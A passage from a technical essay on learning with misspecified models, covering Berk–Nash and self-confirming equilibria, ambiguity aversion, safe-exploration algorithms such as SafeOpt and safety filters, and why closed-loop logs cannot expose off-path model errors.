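Esponda and Pouzo give an example in which the learner can't settle on one action. A firm can charge 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high price, with a standard deviation of 1, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. The firm considers demand lines of the form a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true line, with a = 42 and b = 4, is outside these ranges.

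If the firm always charges 2, the line with a = 40 and b = 3 fits perfectly. But this line predicts sales of 10 at a price of 10, and so revenue of 100, so the firm raises its price. If it always charges 10, every line that fits predicts revenue of more than 50 at a price of 2, so the firm goes back to 2.

The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the firm charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the remaining one. The best-fitting line then has a = 40 and b = 10/3, and it predicts revenue of 66.7 at either price, which leaves the firm indifferent. Average revenue across the mixture is also 66.7, so a manager who looked only at total revenue would find the forecast perfect. But at the high price, the line predicts sales of 6.7 and the firm sells about 2. That gap is almost five standard deviations, large enough to notice the first time the firm charges 10.

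A model that visibly misfits the data can still lead to a good policy. Esponda and Pouzo also describe a worker who faces a progressive income tax and doesn't realise that the marginal rate rises with income. For illustration, suppose that the tax on an income of z is z²/200, that earning z costs the worker z²/200 in effort, and that income varies a little by chance. The best target income is 50. A worker who assumes that tax is a fixed percentage of income mistakes the average rate for the marginal rate and aims for 67. A worker who fits a straight line with an intercept to the same tax bills aims for 50. The straight line is also false, but it has the right slope near the worker's usual income, and the choice depends only on the slope.

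### Which rest points can learning reach?

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of short-sighted Bayesian learners settles down, it does so at a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Their proof adds small random changes to the payoffs so that behaviour varies smoothly with beliefs. The converse fails, because learners who always choose exactly the best action may be unable to reach some equilibria from any open-minded prior. Learners can reach any equilibrium if they make occasional mistakes that die out over time.

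Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack proved a sharper result in 2021, described in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026), that only *uniform* Berk–Nash equilibria can be long-run outcomes of misspecified Bayesian learning. The restriction matters when several models tie for the best fit but make different predictions about the data. Chance then keeps moving the belief from one model to another, so an action can last only if it is a good choice whichever model the belief currently favors. Models with identical on-path predictions don't cause these swings, so the result doesn't rule out ordinary self-confirming equilibria.

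These theorems describe where behaviour can settle, but it may never settle. Dai and colleagues analyse a learner that uses posterior sampling to choose between two actions, with two candidate models that may both be false. If the models recommend the same action, the learner always takes it, but the outcome is less obvious when they disagree.

One of their applications is a firm that is wrong about how strongly customers respond to price. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the firm considers two demand lines, a high one of 12 − p and a low one of 8 − p, where p is the price. The best price is 6 under the high line and 4 under the low line. In each period the firm draws one of the lines, charges that line's best price and updates the probability it assigns to each line.

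Let Δ₆ be the average amount by which one period at a price of 6 raises the log-odds of the high line against the low line, and let Δ₄ be the same for a price of 4. If sales have a variance of 1 around their average, each Δ is half the difference between the two lines' squared prediction errors. The signs of Δ₆ and Δ₄ determine the long-run behaviour.

| True demand | Average sales at 6 and at 4 | Δ₆ | Δ₄ | Regime | Price in the long run | Average loss |
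|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 − 0.5p | 4.5 and 5.5 | +2 | −2 | Self-confirming | 6 for ever or 4 for ever | 0 or 5 |
| 17 − 2p | 5 and 9 | +4 | +12 | One model dominant | 6 | 6 |
| 15 − 2p | 3 and 7 | −4 | +4 | Self-defeating | Each price half the time | 5 |

The loss is the revenue the firm gives up per period by not always charging the better of the two prices.

In the self-confirming regime, each line gains support when the firm charges the price that would be best if that line were true. Chance early on determines which line wins, and each wins half the time if the firm starts with equal odds. The firm then either charges the better price of 6 or loses 5 per period for ever. Dai and colleagues use "self-confirming" more loosely than game theorists do. At a price of 6, the high line predicts sales of 6 but the firm sells 4.5, so the data contradict the winning model even though they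 favour it over its rival. Both outcomes are Berk–Nash equilibria, and anyone who compared the forecasts with the sales figures could detect the misfit.

When one model is dominant, it fits better at both prices and the firm always ends up with it. Dai and colleagues list the average regret in this regime as zero, but that is true only if the action that is optimal under the better-fitting model is in fact the better one. In the table's second example, the high line fits better at both prices, but the price that is optimal under it earns 30 per period, while the other earns 36.

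In the self-defeating regime, each line loses support when the firm charges the price that is best under it. At 6 the firm sells less than the high line predicts, which favours the low line. At 4 it sells more than the low line predicts, which favours the high line. However much data the firm collects, the probabilities keep fluctuating and the firm keeps switching prices. Regret grows in proportion to time, as it does when the firm in the first example settles on the wrong price.

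Dai and colleagues give conditions under which a learner with more than two candidate models keeps switching among all of them, and conditions under which it eliminates some. They expect elimination to be the usual outcome in large sets, because otherwise the evidence would have to keep every model under consideration at once.

The constant switching also depends on the firm having so few models. Suppose true demand is 15 − 2p and the firm can choose any intercept a for its line a − p. At a steady price p, the best-fitting intercept is 15 − p, and the best price for that line is half the intercept. The firm therefore settles at a price of 5 with an intercept of 10, where it correctly predicts sales of 5. Its revenue is 25, compared with 28.1 at the best price, 3.75. Dai and colleagues note that the same error about the slope produces a stable Berk–Nash equilibrium when the set of models is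 continuous and the firm maximises expected profit. The extra flexibility makes the forecasts exact and ends the switching, but the slope is still wrong, and the firm, like Sargent's government, cannot detect the error from the data it produces at the settled price.

### Finding the equilibria by computer

An engineer might want to know in advance where a system with a simplified model will settle. Zhu and Han (2026), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, express the conditions for an equilibrium as a single system of equations and inequalities. With a finite list of models, one can check each in turn:

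1. Compute the best policy under the model.
2. Compute how often that policy visits each state-action pair in the true system.
3. Check whether any other model on the list fits those pairs better. If none does, the model and its policy are an equilibrium.

The second and third steps require the true system, or a simulator good enough to replace it. The method can therefore help a designer test simplified models against a detailed one, but a learner that doesn't know the true system can't use it.

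When none of a learner's models is true, Zhu and Han propose choosing among them as one would choose among slot machines. The learner runs each model's policy for a while, measures how badly the model fits the resulting data, and gradually favours the models that fit best. They tested this on a system with three states and two actions, using four models made by mixing the truth with 5, 15, 30 or 45 percent noise. By the end of 1,500 rounds, the learner was choosing the most accurate model about 82 percent of the time.

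This test was easy because the model with the least noise fits best whatever the policy. The method can go wrong when the policy affects which model fits best, because it scores each model on data from that model's own policy instead of comparing the models on the same data. In the self-defeating example, each demand line is off by 3 units at the price it recommends, so the two lines get the same score and the learner could settle on either. But at the price each line recommends, the other line is off by only 1 unit.

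## Why does caution leave the error untested?

The robot in case (a) stays off the bridge because its model predicts a slow crossing. A robot can also stay off a bridge because it expects an accident there. How long a mistake about danger lasts depends on whether the robot crosses the bridge or avoids it as a result.

Suppose a bridge can hold 500 kilograms, but a robot's model gives its limit as 300. The robot weighs 400 kilograms when carrying a heavy parcel, so it takes every heavy parcel by road. Those trips provide no evidence about the bridge, so a safe place that the robot believes is unsafe can stay off limits for ever.

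If the robot instead believes that a weak bridge is strong, it discovers the error only when it has a reason to cross. In case (c) the weak bridge was also slow, so the error stayed hidden until the road closed. If the bridge had been fast, the robot would have driven onto it with its first heavy parcel, and the accident would have corrected the model.

Over the years, accidents remove the errors that make dangerous places look attractive. The robot is left with safe places that it avoids for no good reason and dangers that it has never had a reason to approach. An engineer who responds to an accident by demanding a larger safety margin prevents some further accidents but also puts more safe bridges off limits. The engineer hears only about the accidents, because nobody reports a needless detour.

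### A preference for known odds

Caution can keep a learner from trying other actions even when it fears no particular danger. Many people prefer a bet whose odds they know to one whose odds they don't, which economists call *ambiguity aversion*. In 2015 Battigalli and colleagues proved that this preference makes more self-confirming equilibria possible.

In their main example, a player can take a sure payment, say 1.25, or enter one of two games in which the player and an opponent each choose heads or tails. The small game pays the player 2 if the choices match and 1 if they don't, and the big game pays 4 or 0. The player faces a new opponent from a large population each round, and the opponents want the choices to differ. In equilibrium, half of them choose heads in any game that people play, so the small game pays 1.5 on average and the big game pays 2.

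A player who doesn't mind ambiguity ends up in the big game. If such a player thinks opponents there choose heads with probability q, heads is worth 4q and tails 4(1 − q). The better of the two is worth at least 2 whatever q is, which is more than the familiar 1.5.

An ambiguity-averse player gives extra weight to bad possibilities. For each possible way m that the opponents might be playing, let U(a, m) be the average payoff of action a, and let μ(m) be the probability that the player gives to m. The player values the action at

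V(a) = φ⁻¹( Σ μ(m) φ(U(a, m)) ),

where φ is a rising curve that flattens out as payoffs grow. One such curve is φ(U) = −e^(−αU), and a larger α means more aversion. If all the possibilities give the same U, then V equals U and the aversion makes no difference.

Suppose a player who has only played the small game thinks that in the big game either all opponents choose heads or all choose tails, with equal probability. Heads and tails each average 4 under one possibility and 0 under the other. With α = 0.5, the formula gives either choice a value of 1.13, so the player stays in the small game for an expected 1.5 and gives up 0.5 per round for ever. A player can stay in the small game like this once α reaches about 0.26. When α is above about 2.44, a player can stay with the sure payment of 1.25 without ever learning anything about either game.

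The general proof holds the player's beliefs fixed and compares a choice the player has made for a long time with any untried alternative.

1. The player has seen what the usual choice pays. Every possibility that still fits the record gives this choice the same average payoff, so its value doesn't depend on the player's aversion.
2. The remaining possibilities can disagree about the alternative. More aversion then lowers its value, or at best leaves it unchanged.
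3. If the usual choice was at least as good as the alternative before, it still is.

Every equilibrium therefore remains an equilibrium when aversion increases, and new ones can appear. Battigalli and colleagues open their paper with an Italian proverb saying that people who leave the old road for a new one know what they are leaving but not what they will find.

The first step of the proof assumes that players observe their own payoffs. If they don't, repeating their usual choice doesn't make it any less ambiguous. In the example, an extremely ambiguity-averse player would then accept only the sure payment, which a neutral player never takes.

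Players must also be unable to commit to a coin flip. A player who enters the big game and uses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails gets 2 on average, whatever the opponents do. If all players can commit to random choices like this, ambiguity aversion doesn't change the set of equilibria.

*Ambiguity Attitudes and Self-Confirming Equilibrium in Sequential Games* (Battigalli, Catonini and colleagues, 2018) shows by example that the theorem can also fail when a player moves several times in one game. Ambiguity-averse players may not want to carry out their earlier plans once new information arrives. Those who foresee this plan differently, and the new plan can make leaving the usual path more attractive. The theorem holds if nobody moves more than once in any play of the game. In every case, ambiguity-averse players can still settle on any outcome that ambiguity-neutral players can.

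In an article from his university, Bocconi, Battigalli applies the idea to economic policy. Governments learn the risks only of the policies they use, so a government that dislikes ambiguity, or depends on voters who dislike it, will tend to keep the policies it has.

### Fear that every model is wrong

The players in the 2015 theorem don't know which of several models is right, but they assume that one of them is. Formenti studies players who fear that all their models are wrong, and finds that increasing this fear can remove an equilibrium.

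In the counterexample, a player chooses between a fixed payment of 0.5 and a bet that pays 1 if the opponent plays left and 0 otherwise. Every opponent plays left, and the player sees this each round. The player still worries that the true probability of left might be some lower number p. To value the bet, the player looks for the p that makes

p + k(1 − p)²

as small as possible. The first term is what the bet would pay on average, and the second is a penalty for straying from the model that fits the record. A smaller k means more fear.

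With k = 1, the minimum is 0.75, at p = 0.5, so the player keeps betting. With k = 0.4, the minimum is 0.4, at p = 0, so the player switches to the fixed payment even though the bet has paid 1 every time. The fixed payment is the same whether or not the model is wrong, so fear of a wrong model lowers only the bet's value.

The theorem holds again if we assume that players see their own payoffs and that they worry only about errors that would leave their observations unchanged. Players then have no doubt about the payoff of a well-tested action, and the three steps of the proof work again. Formenti points out that the second assumption is strong, because such players behave as if they no longer feared that their models were wrong in the original sense.

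Whether caution entrenches the status quo therefore depends on how much a learner trusts its own record. The 2015 theorem applies to a robot that treats an average over many trials as certain. But trusting the record less doesn't correct untested errors. The player in the counterexample gives up a good bet for a payment and learns nothing new about how well the untried options work.

### Why averse learners experiment less

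The theorem compares the points where learning can end. In *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019) study how an ambiguity-averse learner reaches such a point. They use an urn in which a third of the balls are black and the rest are green or yellow in an unknown proportion. In each round the player bets on a colour, wins 1 euro if a ball of that colour is drawn, and learns only whether the bet won.

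Suppose the player thinks it equally likely that none, a third or two thirds of the balls are yellow. A first bet on yellow then wins with probability 1/3, the same as a bet on black. A neutral player gives up nothing by trying yellow and may learn something. An averse player values the bet on yellow at less than 1/3, so to experiment, this player must take a bet they value less than the bet on black.

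Suppose a player bets on yellow once and stays with it only after a win. With a discount factor of 0.39, this plan is better than always betting on black if α = 1, but worse if α = 2. If two thirds of the balls are yellow, a player who follows the plan has a one-in-three chance of losing the first bet, after which they bet on black forever and win half as often as they would on yellow. A player who never tries yellow is certain to have this lower win rate.

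Battigalli and colleagues prove a general version of this result for problems in which only one option has unknown odds. An averse learner stops experimenting no later than a neutral one with the same initial belief, and whenever the averse learner ends up with the best option, the neutral one does too. In these problems, aversion can make the learner settle sooner and make a bad final choice more likely, but it doesn't add any new choices on which the learner could settle.

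Someone who dislikes not knowing the odds can learn about yellow only by making the bet they dislike. That dislike does give them a reason to find out the odds, and they would typically pay more than others for a report on the urn's contents if one were for sale.

A 2012 experiment by Anderson supports this account. Anderson measured how much people would pay for information about an uncertain option and how often they tried it. According to Battigalli and colleagues, the participants experimented too little for expected utility maximisation to explain both results.

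Avoidance can also spread from one option to others that look like it. Suppose a player in a computer game meets beans of various shapes and markings, and can tell a good bean from a bad one only by eating it. If only the round spotted beans are bad, a player who has eaten a few of them may decide to avoid all spotted beans. That player never finds out that the long spotted ones are good. If the game showed the value of every bean, eaten or not, the player would soon discover the mistake.

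### Harm that cannot be undone

Patience corrects many of the errors described in earlier sections. For example, a learner might have a known option that yields 1 every time and an untried option that has a 0.3 probability of yielding 2 every time and otherwise always yields 0. A patient learner tries the second option because it can return to the first if the second yields 0.

Now suppose that some failures are permanent. With probability 0.3 the untried option still pays 2 for ever. With probability 0.4 it pays 0 once and the learner goes back. With the remaining probability of 0.3 the learner is trapped at 0 for good. Expressed as a steady payoff per period, trying the option is worth

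0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × δ + 0.3 × 0 = 0.6 + 0.4δ,

where δ is the discount factor. This is below 1 for every δ below 1, so no amount of patience makes the trial worthwhile.

Enough patience can still outweigh a smaller risk of a trap, but it takes more patience than if there were no risk. In the table, the chance of a permanent 2 is always 0.3, and the rest of the probability goes to harmless failures.

| Probability of a trap | The learner tries the option if δ is above |
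|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 |
| 0.1 | 0.667 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | never |

For a very patient learner, the loss from a harmless failure barely matters compared with the chances of gaining or losing 1 per period forever. When both chances are 0.3, the expected gain and loss cancel out, so the small loss from a harmless failure is enough to make the trial not worthwhile.

Noise makes this worse because one trial is no longer enough. If an option has a 1 percent chance of trapping the learner each time, and the learner needs 50 trials to judge it, the learner has about a 39 percent chance of getting trapped before finishing the test.

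Refusing the trial is the right decision if the learner's probabilities are correct. But if the option carries no risk and always yields 2, the learner permanently gives up half the reward it could get. Its record looks the same in both cases because it never tries the option. The dogmatic prior described earlier works the same way, using an invented danger that any departure from a policy leads to hell.

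### Approaching a danger step by step

Real dangers often build up gradually, so a learner may be able to approach one and turn back in time. Engineers have used this idea to design algorithms for *safe exploration*, in which a system learns while trying only actions it already believes to be safe.

The best-known is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015. It tunes a machine's settings when their effect on safety is unknown. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), it requires two things to be known in advance: at least one safe setting, and a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how fast safety can change from one setting to another. *A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design* (2023) describes the procedure as follows.

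1. From all measurements so far, the algorithm computes for every setting x a range that very probably contains its true safety value. It keeps only the part that overlaps with earlier ranges, so a range never widens.
2. It certifies a new setting x′ if some certified setting x satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. Here l(x) is the lower end of the range at x, d is the distance between the two settings, and h is the lowest acceptable safety value. Even the steepest possible drop between x and x′ would then leave x′ safe.
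3. Among the certified settings, it lists those that might still turn out to be the best. It also lists the *expanders*, where a good result would allow it to certify at least one more setting.
4. It tests whichever listed setting has the widest range, and returns to step 1.

To see how the certified set grows, suppose a bridge is safe as long as it sags by no more than 50 millimetres, and each kilogram adds 0.1 millimetres. The bridge can therefore safely hold up to 500 kilograms, but the robot knows only that 100 kilograms is safe. The robot can change its weight in steps of 50 kilograms, and a gauge shows the sag exactly.

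If the engineers set L at 0.2 millimetres per kilogram, twice the true figure, the robot starts with a sag of 10 millimetres and 40 to spare. Under the assumed L, another 200 kilograms would add at most 40 millimetres of sag, so the robot certifies 300 kilograms. It measures a sag of 30 millimetres at that load and certifies 400 kilograms, then measures 40 millimetres and certifies 450. At 450 kilograms it has 5 millimetres to spare, which allows only 25 more kilograms under the assumed L, so it stops.

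| Assumed L (mm per kg) | Heaviest weight the robot certifies |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (true value) | 500 kg |
| 0.2 | 450 kg |
| 0.4 | 350 kg |
| 0.8 | 150 kg |
| 1.0 | 100 kg |

With L at 0.4 or above, the robot never takes a heavy parcel across, although the bridge would hold it. All its measurements fit a bridge that sags by 0.4 millimetres per kilogram beyond 350 kilograms and would be unsafe at 400. Repeating the crossings it has already certified would not rule out such a bridge.

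SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best setting therefore depends on where it starts. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which extends the algorithm to robots with several safety limits, compares its result with the best that any safe algorithm could reach from the same starting set. There can be a better setting that no safe algorithm could reach from there. A motor might run safely at low and high speeds but shake itself apart in between, and an algorithm that starts at low speed will then never certify the high speeds as safe.

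An engineer who doesn't know L has to choose a value high enough to be safe. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that the worst-case constant is typically very large and prevents the set from expanding. Some variants drop L and rely on the statistical model's own ranges, so the assumptions about smoothness become part of that model. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes one such variant, whose reachable set also grows from a safe starting point until the model can certify nothing more.

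### Moving systems

A machine that moves can also enter a safe place that has no safe exit. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) adds a state to the safe set only if the machine can both reach it and return without breaking the safety rule. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) keeps one set of states that are safe even on a pessimistic estimate and another of states that might be safe on an optimistic one. The machine moves only within the pessimistic set and heads for places where a measurement could add states from the optimistic set to the pessimistic one.

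Many earlier methods enlarged the safe set before looking for a good policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) combines the two steps by adding reward bonuses for exploring and for enlarging the set. Other methods try to reduce the amount of computation. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) keeps SafeOpt's rule that ranges never widen, which ensures that the safe set never shrinks. In all these methods, the machine still collects data only where it can establish safety from what it already knows.

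In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) work out where such a process ends. Their model lists every next state that is still possible for each state-action pair. A *feasible zone* is a set of pairs from which the machine can stay safe forever, whichever listed states occur. The algorithm finds the largest feasible zone under the current model, collects data throughout that zone, removes every next state that the data and the Lipschitz constant rule out, and repeats.

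The zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. If there are finitely many states and actions, the zone and the model both stop changing after a finite number of rounds. The zone is then as large as the model allows, and the model is as certain as data from the zone can make it. Each confirms the other, much as the policy and the model do in a self-confirming equilibrium. Yang and colleagues also prove that the zone can grow only if data from inside it change the model's predictions outside it. Such a change requires some assumption about continuity.

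In their simulations, a slightly larger L could make the algorithm stop almost immediately. One task is to keep a moving object within limits on its position and speed by pushing it one way or the other. The true value of L is 1.73, and with that value the algorithm found the entire feasible zone in 8 rounds. With 1.90, an overstatement of 10 percent, it took 10 rounds. With 2.00, an overstatement of 16 percent, it stopped after 2 rounds with 1.08 percent of the zone, and with 2.50 it stopped after one round with 0.84 percent. At these two higher values, as on the bridge with L at 1.0, the algorithm could barely begin exploring, so it never collected the data it needed to continue.

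On a pendulum, the algorithm found 52 percent of the zone with the default settings. It may have missed the rest because of the limits of safe exploration itself, or because the calculation only approximates a problem too hard to solve exactly.

Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value of L and lowering it until the result is reasonable, but never below the true value. They also describe how to estimate L from the steepest changes in existing data. But if those data come from inside the safe zone, they won't include any steeper stretch outside it. The machine is at risk if the estimate is too low, and it can get stuck where it started if the estimate is too high.

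These algorithms do keep a list of the cases they could not certify and mark them as uncertain, so an engineer can read the list and have those cases tested by other means.

### Filters at the boundary

A *safety filter* is a separate module that checks each action a policy proposes. If the action would take the machine out of its safe zone, the filter substitutes another. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, which gives every safe state a number B that falls to zero at the boundary. A common rule requires B to keep at least a fixed share of its value at each step, for example

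B(s′) ≥ 0.8 × B(s).

Suppose a robot works on a loading platform and B is its distance from the edge in metres. The filter lets it cover at most a fifth of the remaining distance per step. From 10 metres it can move to 8, then to 6.4, and after ten steps it is still at least 1.07 metres away.

Filters usually also have to allow for errors in the model. If the robot might overshoot by 0.5 metres, the filter has to subtract 0.5 metres from every move. At distance B it then permits a planned move of 0.2B − 0.5, which falls to zero at 2.5 metres. If the robot actually overshoots by at most 0.1 metres, a margin of 0.1 metres would be enough, and the filter could let it approach to 0.5 metres. But if its grip near the edge might differ from its grip elsewhere, the robot has to drive there to find out, and the filter doesn't let it come closer than 2.5 metres, so it can't collect the measurements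 that could justify a smaller margin.

Even data from near a boundary tend to lack excitation, meaning that the actions vary too little. In the moving-object task of Yang and colleagues, when the object is at one limit of its position and moving back at full speed, only one of the five possible pushes is safe. A log of such moments contains only that push, so it can't show what the push contributes.

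A filter can also hide errors in the policy behind it. The policy proposes an action, the filter blocks it, and the log records what happened after the substitute. Nobody sees what the proposed action would have done, so the policy's model may go on recommending it. If an engineer later loosens the filter, the machine will rely on that model in the region where it has the least data. (Some filters hand over to a backup controller, whose own actions may be off-path too.)

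Yang and colleagues write that people usually design these filters' constraints by hand and make them so strict that the safe zone is unreasonably small. A neural network can instead learn the zone from existing data, but this works only as well as the data cover the dangerous region, and such data are often scarce where safety matters most.

### The case for caution

A cautious learner can be right to leave an option untested even when it is probably harmless. Suppose the bridge would save the robot 4 minutes on each of its remaining 1,000 deliveries, but the robot would lose 100,000 minutes of work in an accident. The bridge could save 4,000 minutes in total, so a first crossing is worthwhile only if the chance of an accident is below about 4 percent. At 5 percent the robot should stay on the road, although in nineteen cases out of twenty the bridge would have been safe and saved it the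 4,000 minutes.

The robot can also stop taking a needless detour later, but it can't undo an accident. If an inspector certifies the bridge next year, for example, the robot can start using it.

Caution need not prevent good performance either, since safe steps may lead to the best policy. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) sample a finite set of models that might describe the machine and require its behaviour to satisfy the safety limits in every one. They prove that, under regularity conditions, the machine stays safe throughout learning with high probability, and that it can find a nearly optimal policy from a finite amount of data. Real robots using the method also explored safely and efficiently.

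In the simulations by Yang and colleagues, the algorithm never broke a safety limit, and it found 96 percent of the feasible zone in a task with an obstacle to avoid. How much of the zone it found depended heavily on what it knew at the start. When the engineers gave it the true behaviour of the moving object only very close to the resting point, it certified 0.44 percent of the zone. It certified the whole zone when they doubled the radius of the states they described and kept the same Lipschitz constant and safety rule.

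## Can data from the unchanged loop ever expose the error?

No statistical test on a robot's log can expose an error in its model if the model differs from the truth only off-path, in situations the robot's policy never reaches. Suppose an engineer suspects that a robot is avoiding a safe bridge. If the model is wrong only about what happens on the bridge, the engineer can't confirm the error by analyzing logs from a robot that never crosses it.

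Suppose the log contains the states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on up to s_n. The probability of this log under a model M is a product with two factors for each step:

π(a_t | the log up to s_t) × M(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

The first factor is the probability that the policy chooses a_t. It doesn't depend on which model is true, because the robot chooses its actions from what it has recorded. Suppose two models, M₀ and M₁, agree on every on-path pair.

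1. Every pair in the log is on-path, so the second factor has the same value under both models at every step.
2. Every possible log therefore has the same probability under both models. The ratio of the two probabilities, the *likelihood ratio*, is 1 after any number of steps.
3. A test is a rule that turns a log into an alarm or no alarm. Since every log is equally probable under both models, so is an alarm.

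A test that raises a false alarm 1 percent of the time when the model is right will also raise an alarm 1 percent of the time when the model is wrong. Ten more years of data would not change either rate. If a coin toss decides which model is true, no method of guessing from the log will be right more than half the time. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) uses this fact in a proof.

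### What the standard checks miss

A goodness-of-fit test examines whether the prediction errors in the log look like pure noise. In case (a), where the robot wrongly believes that the bridge is slow, they do, and the true model would leave exactly the same errors. (The test can catch a misspecified model that visibly misfits the log, such as the one with a single hold-up rate for all loads.)

In held-out validation, an engineer fits the model to part of the log and scores it on the rest. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training data. But if the log contains no bridge crossings, the held-out part contains none either, so the score can't test the model's predictions about crossing the bridge.

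A sequential test runs while the data arrive and can stop at any time. The classic version raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio in favour of a rival model reaches 1/α, which keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most α. If α is 1 percent, the ratio has to reach 100, but in the unchanged loop it stays at 1. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) trace this version of the test back to Abraham Wald in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*.

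Learners that test their own models face the same limit. Cho and Kasa (2015), in *Learning and Model Validation*, study an agent that runs a specification test on its current model using data shaped by its own behaviour. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) considers an agent that switches models when a rival's likelihood is sufficiently higher. In one example, an extreme observation makes the agent drop its model, and the next one makes it switch back. With positive probability it then keeps that model forever, because the action it now repeats is a self-confirming equilibrium.

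### Evidence from accidents

Real loops sometimes depart from their usual path. Roadworks may force the robot onto the bridge, a wheel may slip, or another vehicle may push the robot into a lane it doesn't normally use. These departures can change the likelihood ratio.

Suppose off-path pairs occur with probability p per step, and the two models differ there by a KL divergence of d. All other steps contribute nothing, so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows by pd per step on average if the rival is true. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a test with a false-alarm probability of at most α, if it is certain to detect the rival eventually, needs on average at least

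log(1/α) / (pd)

steps. With p = 0.000001, d = 0.1 and α = 0.01, this is 4.6 divided by 0.0000001, or about 46 million steps. At one step per second, that takes almost a year and a half.

All the evidence comes from about 46 off-path observations, and the rest of the time is spent waiting for them. A d of 0.1 is fairly small, equivalent to two predictions slightly less than half a standard deviation apart. The robot's estimate for the bridge is off by 9 minutes. If crossing times have a standard deviation of 3 minutes, d is 4.5 and a single crossing gives nearly enough evidence, but at the same p the robot still waits about a million steps for that crossing.

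Stopping early doesn't help. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses a general bound for tests that must choose between two models. Under at least one of the models, such a test errs with probability at least ¼e^(−E), where E is the expected evidence in the whole data set. After a million steps in the example, E is 0.1 and the bound is about 23 percent.

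These figures are a rough guide, because Agrawal and colleagues assume independent observations, and accidents tend to cluster. For example, a robot that has slid onto the bridge has to finish the crossing. p can easily be smaller than one in a million if a state can be reached only through several unusual actions. In the example from *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation*, a run is informative only if the policy chooses "hold" at every step before the last. If it chose "hold" with probability 0.1 at each step, six holds in a row would occur once in a million runs.

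Many disturbances provide no evidence of this kind. A draught that cools the boiler changes the temperature deviation x, but the controller responds with its usual adjustment of −kx, so the state-action pair is still on-path. To expose the error, the action has to vary in a way that the state doesn't explain, and the log has to record that variation. If the heater delivers slightly more or less heat than the controller commands and nobody measures the difference, the engineer can easily mistake it for a draught.

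Older data can also help, because a log from an earlier policy may contain pairs that the current policy never produces. Their evidence counts only once, and a learner that discards old data to keep up with a changing world loses it. But in a simple linear system, data from one earlier policy can be enough to expose the error.

### Identification in closed loop

Engineers often can't switch a controller off to study the plant it controls, because the plant would become unsafe or production would stop. In the 1970s they worked out what has to vary for them to study the plant with the controller on.

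As the retuned boiler showed, data from two gains are enough to determine both a and b. Gains of k₁ and k₂ give the closed-loop factors f₁ = a − bk₁ and f₂ = a − bk₂. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

b = (f₁ − f₂)/(k₂ − k₁), and then a = f₁ + bk₁.

Each gain leaves a line of possible plants, and the two lines cross at one point.

Suppose the controller has used a gain of 0.618 for years, with a closed-loop factor of 0.382, and its model is (1, 1). The engineer then lowers the gain to 0.5. The factor rises to 0.5 if the model is right and stays at 0.382 if the heater is unplugged. After 1,000 steps at each gain, the estimate of b has a standard error of about 0.35, which is usually enough to distinguish 1 from 0. If the model is right, the test raises the running cost by 3 percent while the lower gain is in use.

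Söderström, Ljung and Gustavsson (1976), in *Identifiability conditions for linear multivariable systems operating under feedback*, treat systems with many inputs and outputs. The same three engineers survey the field in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (1976). They give several ways to make a linear system identifiable:

- *Switching between controllers.* With n_u inputs and n_y outputs, the engineer needs at least 1 + n_u/n_y linear controllers that differ suitably. When there are as many inputs as outputs, two are enough.
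- *External signals.* If the engineer adds an independent test signal to every input, a single controller is enough, whatever its feedback rule. The signals have to be *persistently exciting*, which means that they keep varying in enough independent ways. A constant offset doesn't qualify.
- *Sufficiently complex feedback.* A fixed controller can be enough by itself if it uses enough past values.

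The boiler shows how complex feedback helps. If the controller also responds to the previous deviation, with u_t = −k₁x_t − k₂x_{t−1}, the next deviation is

x_{t+1} = (a − bk₁)x_t − bk₂x_{t−1} + w.

The data determine both coefficients. The second gives b, and the first then gives a. In all these methods, the heater setting varies while the current temperature stays the same.

Ritschel's lecture course *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2024) gives the general condition under which data from a single, unchanged controller can expose the error. The usual rule u = −kx doesn't meet this condition, but a minimum-variance controller can if the plant responds slowly enough. With the simplest kind of noise, this means an adjustment must take at least two periods to have any effect.

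Later work makes these methods more practical. *Switching Control for Parameter Identifiability of Uncertain Systems* (2015) shows that switching among finitely many linear controllers is generically enough to identify the system's parameters, even with infinitely many candidate systems. Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković (2009), in *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, show that engineers don't always have to disturb every reference signal. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proves that test signals with a finite degree of variation are sufficient. Zhu, Yan and Zhu avoid test signals in industrial predictive controllers by switching the weight that the controller puts on its inputs. They choose the new weight so that control improves during the test.

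Feedback can make an experiment more informative. Gustavsson and colleagues calculated the most informative experiment for a simple process whose output may vary only by a given amount. The best design uses feedback to hold the output as steady as possible, then adds a test signal until the variation reaches the limit. An experiment without feedback can match this only in a special case. However, designing the best feedback requires knowledge of the process that the experiment is supposed to provide.

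The single-controller condition also depends on the system's true order, roughly how many past values affect the next one. Gustavsson and colleagues show that one can't confirm the order from the data afterwards, because for any log from a fixed, noise-free linear controller, some more complicated systems would have produced the same inputs and outputs.

### What can a system report about its own ignorance?

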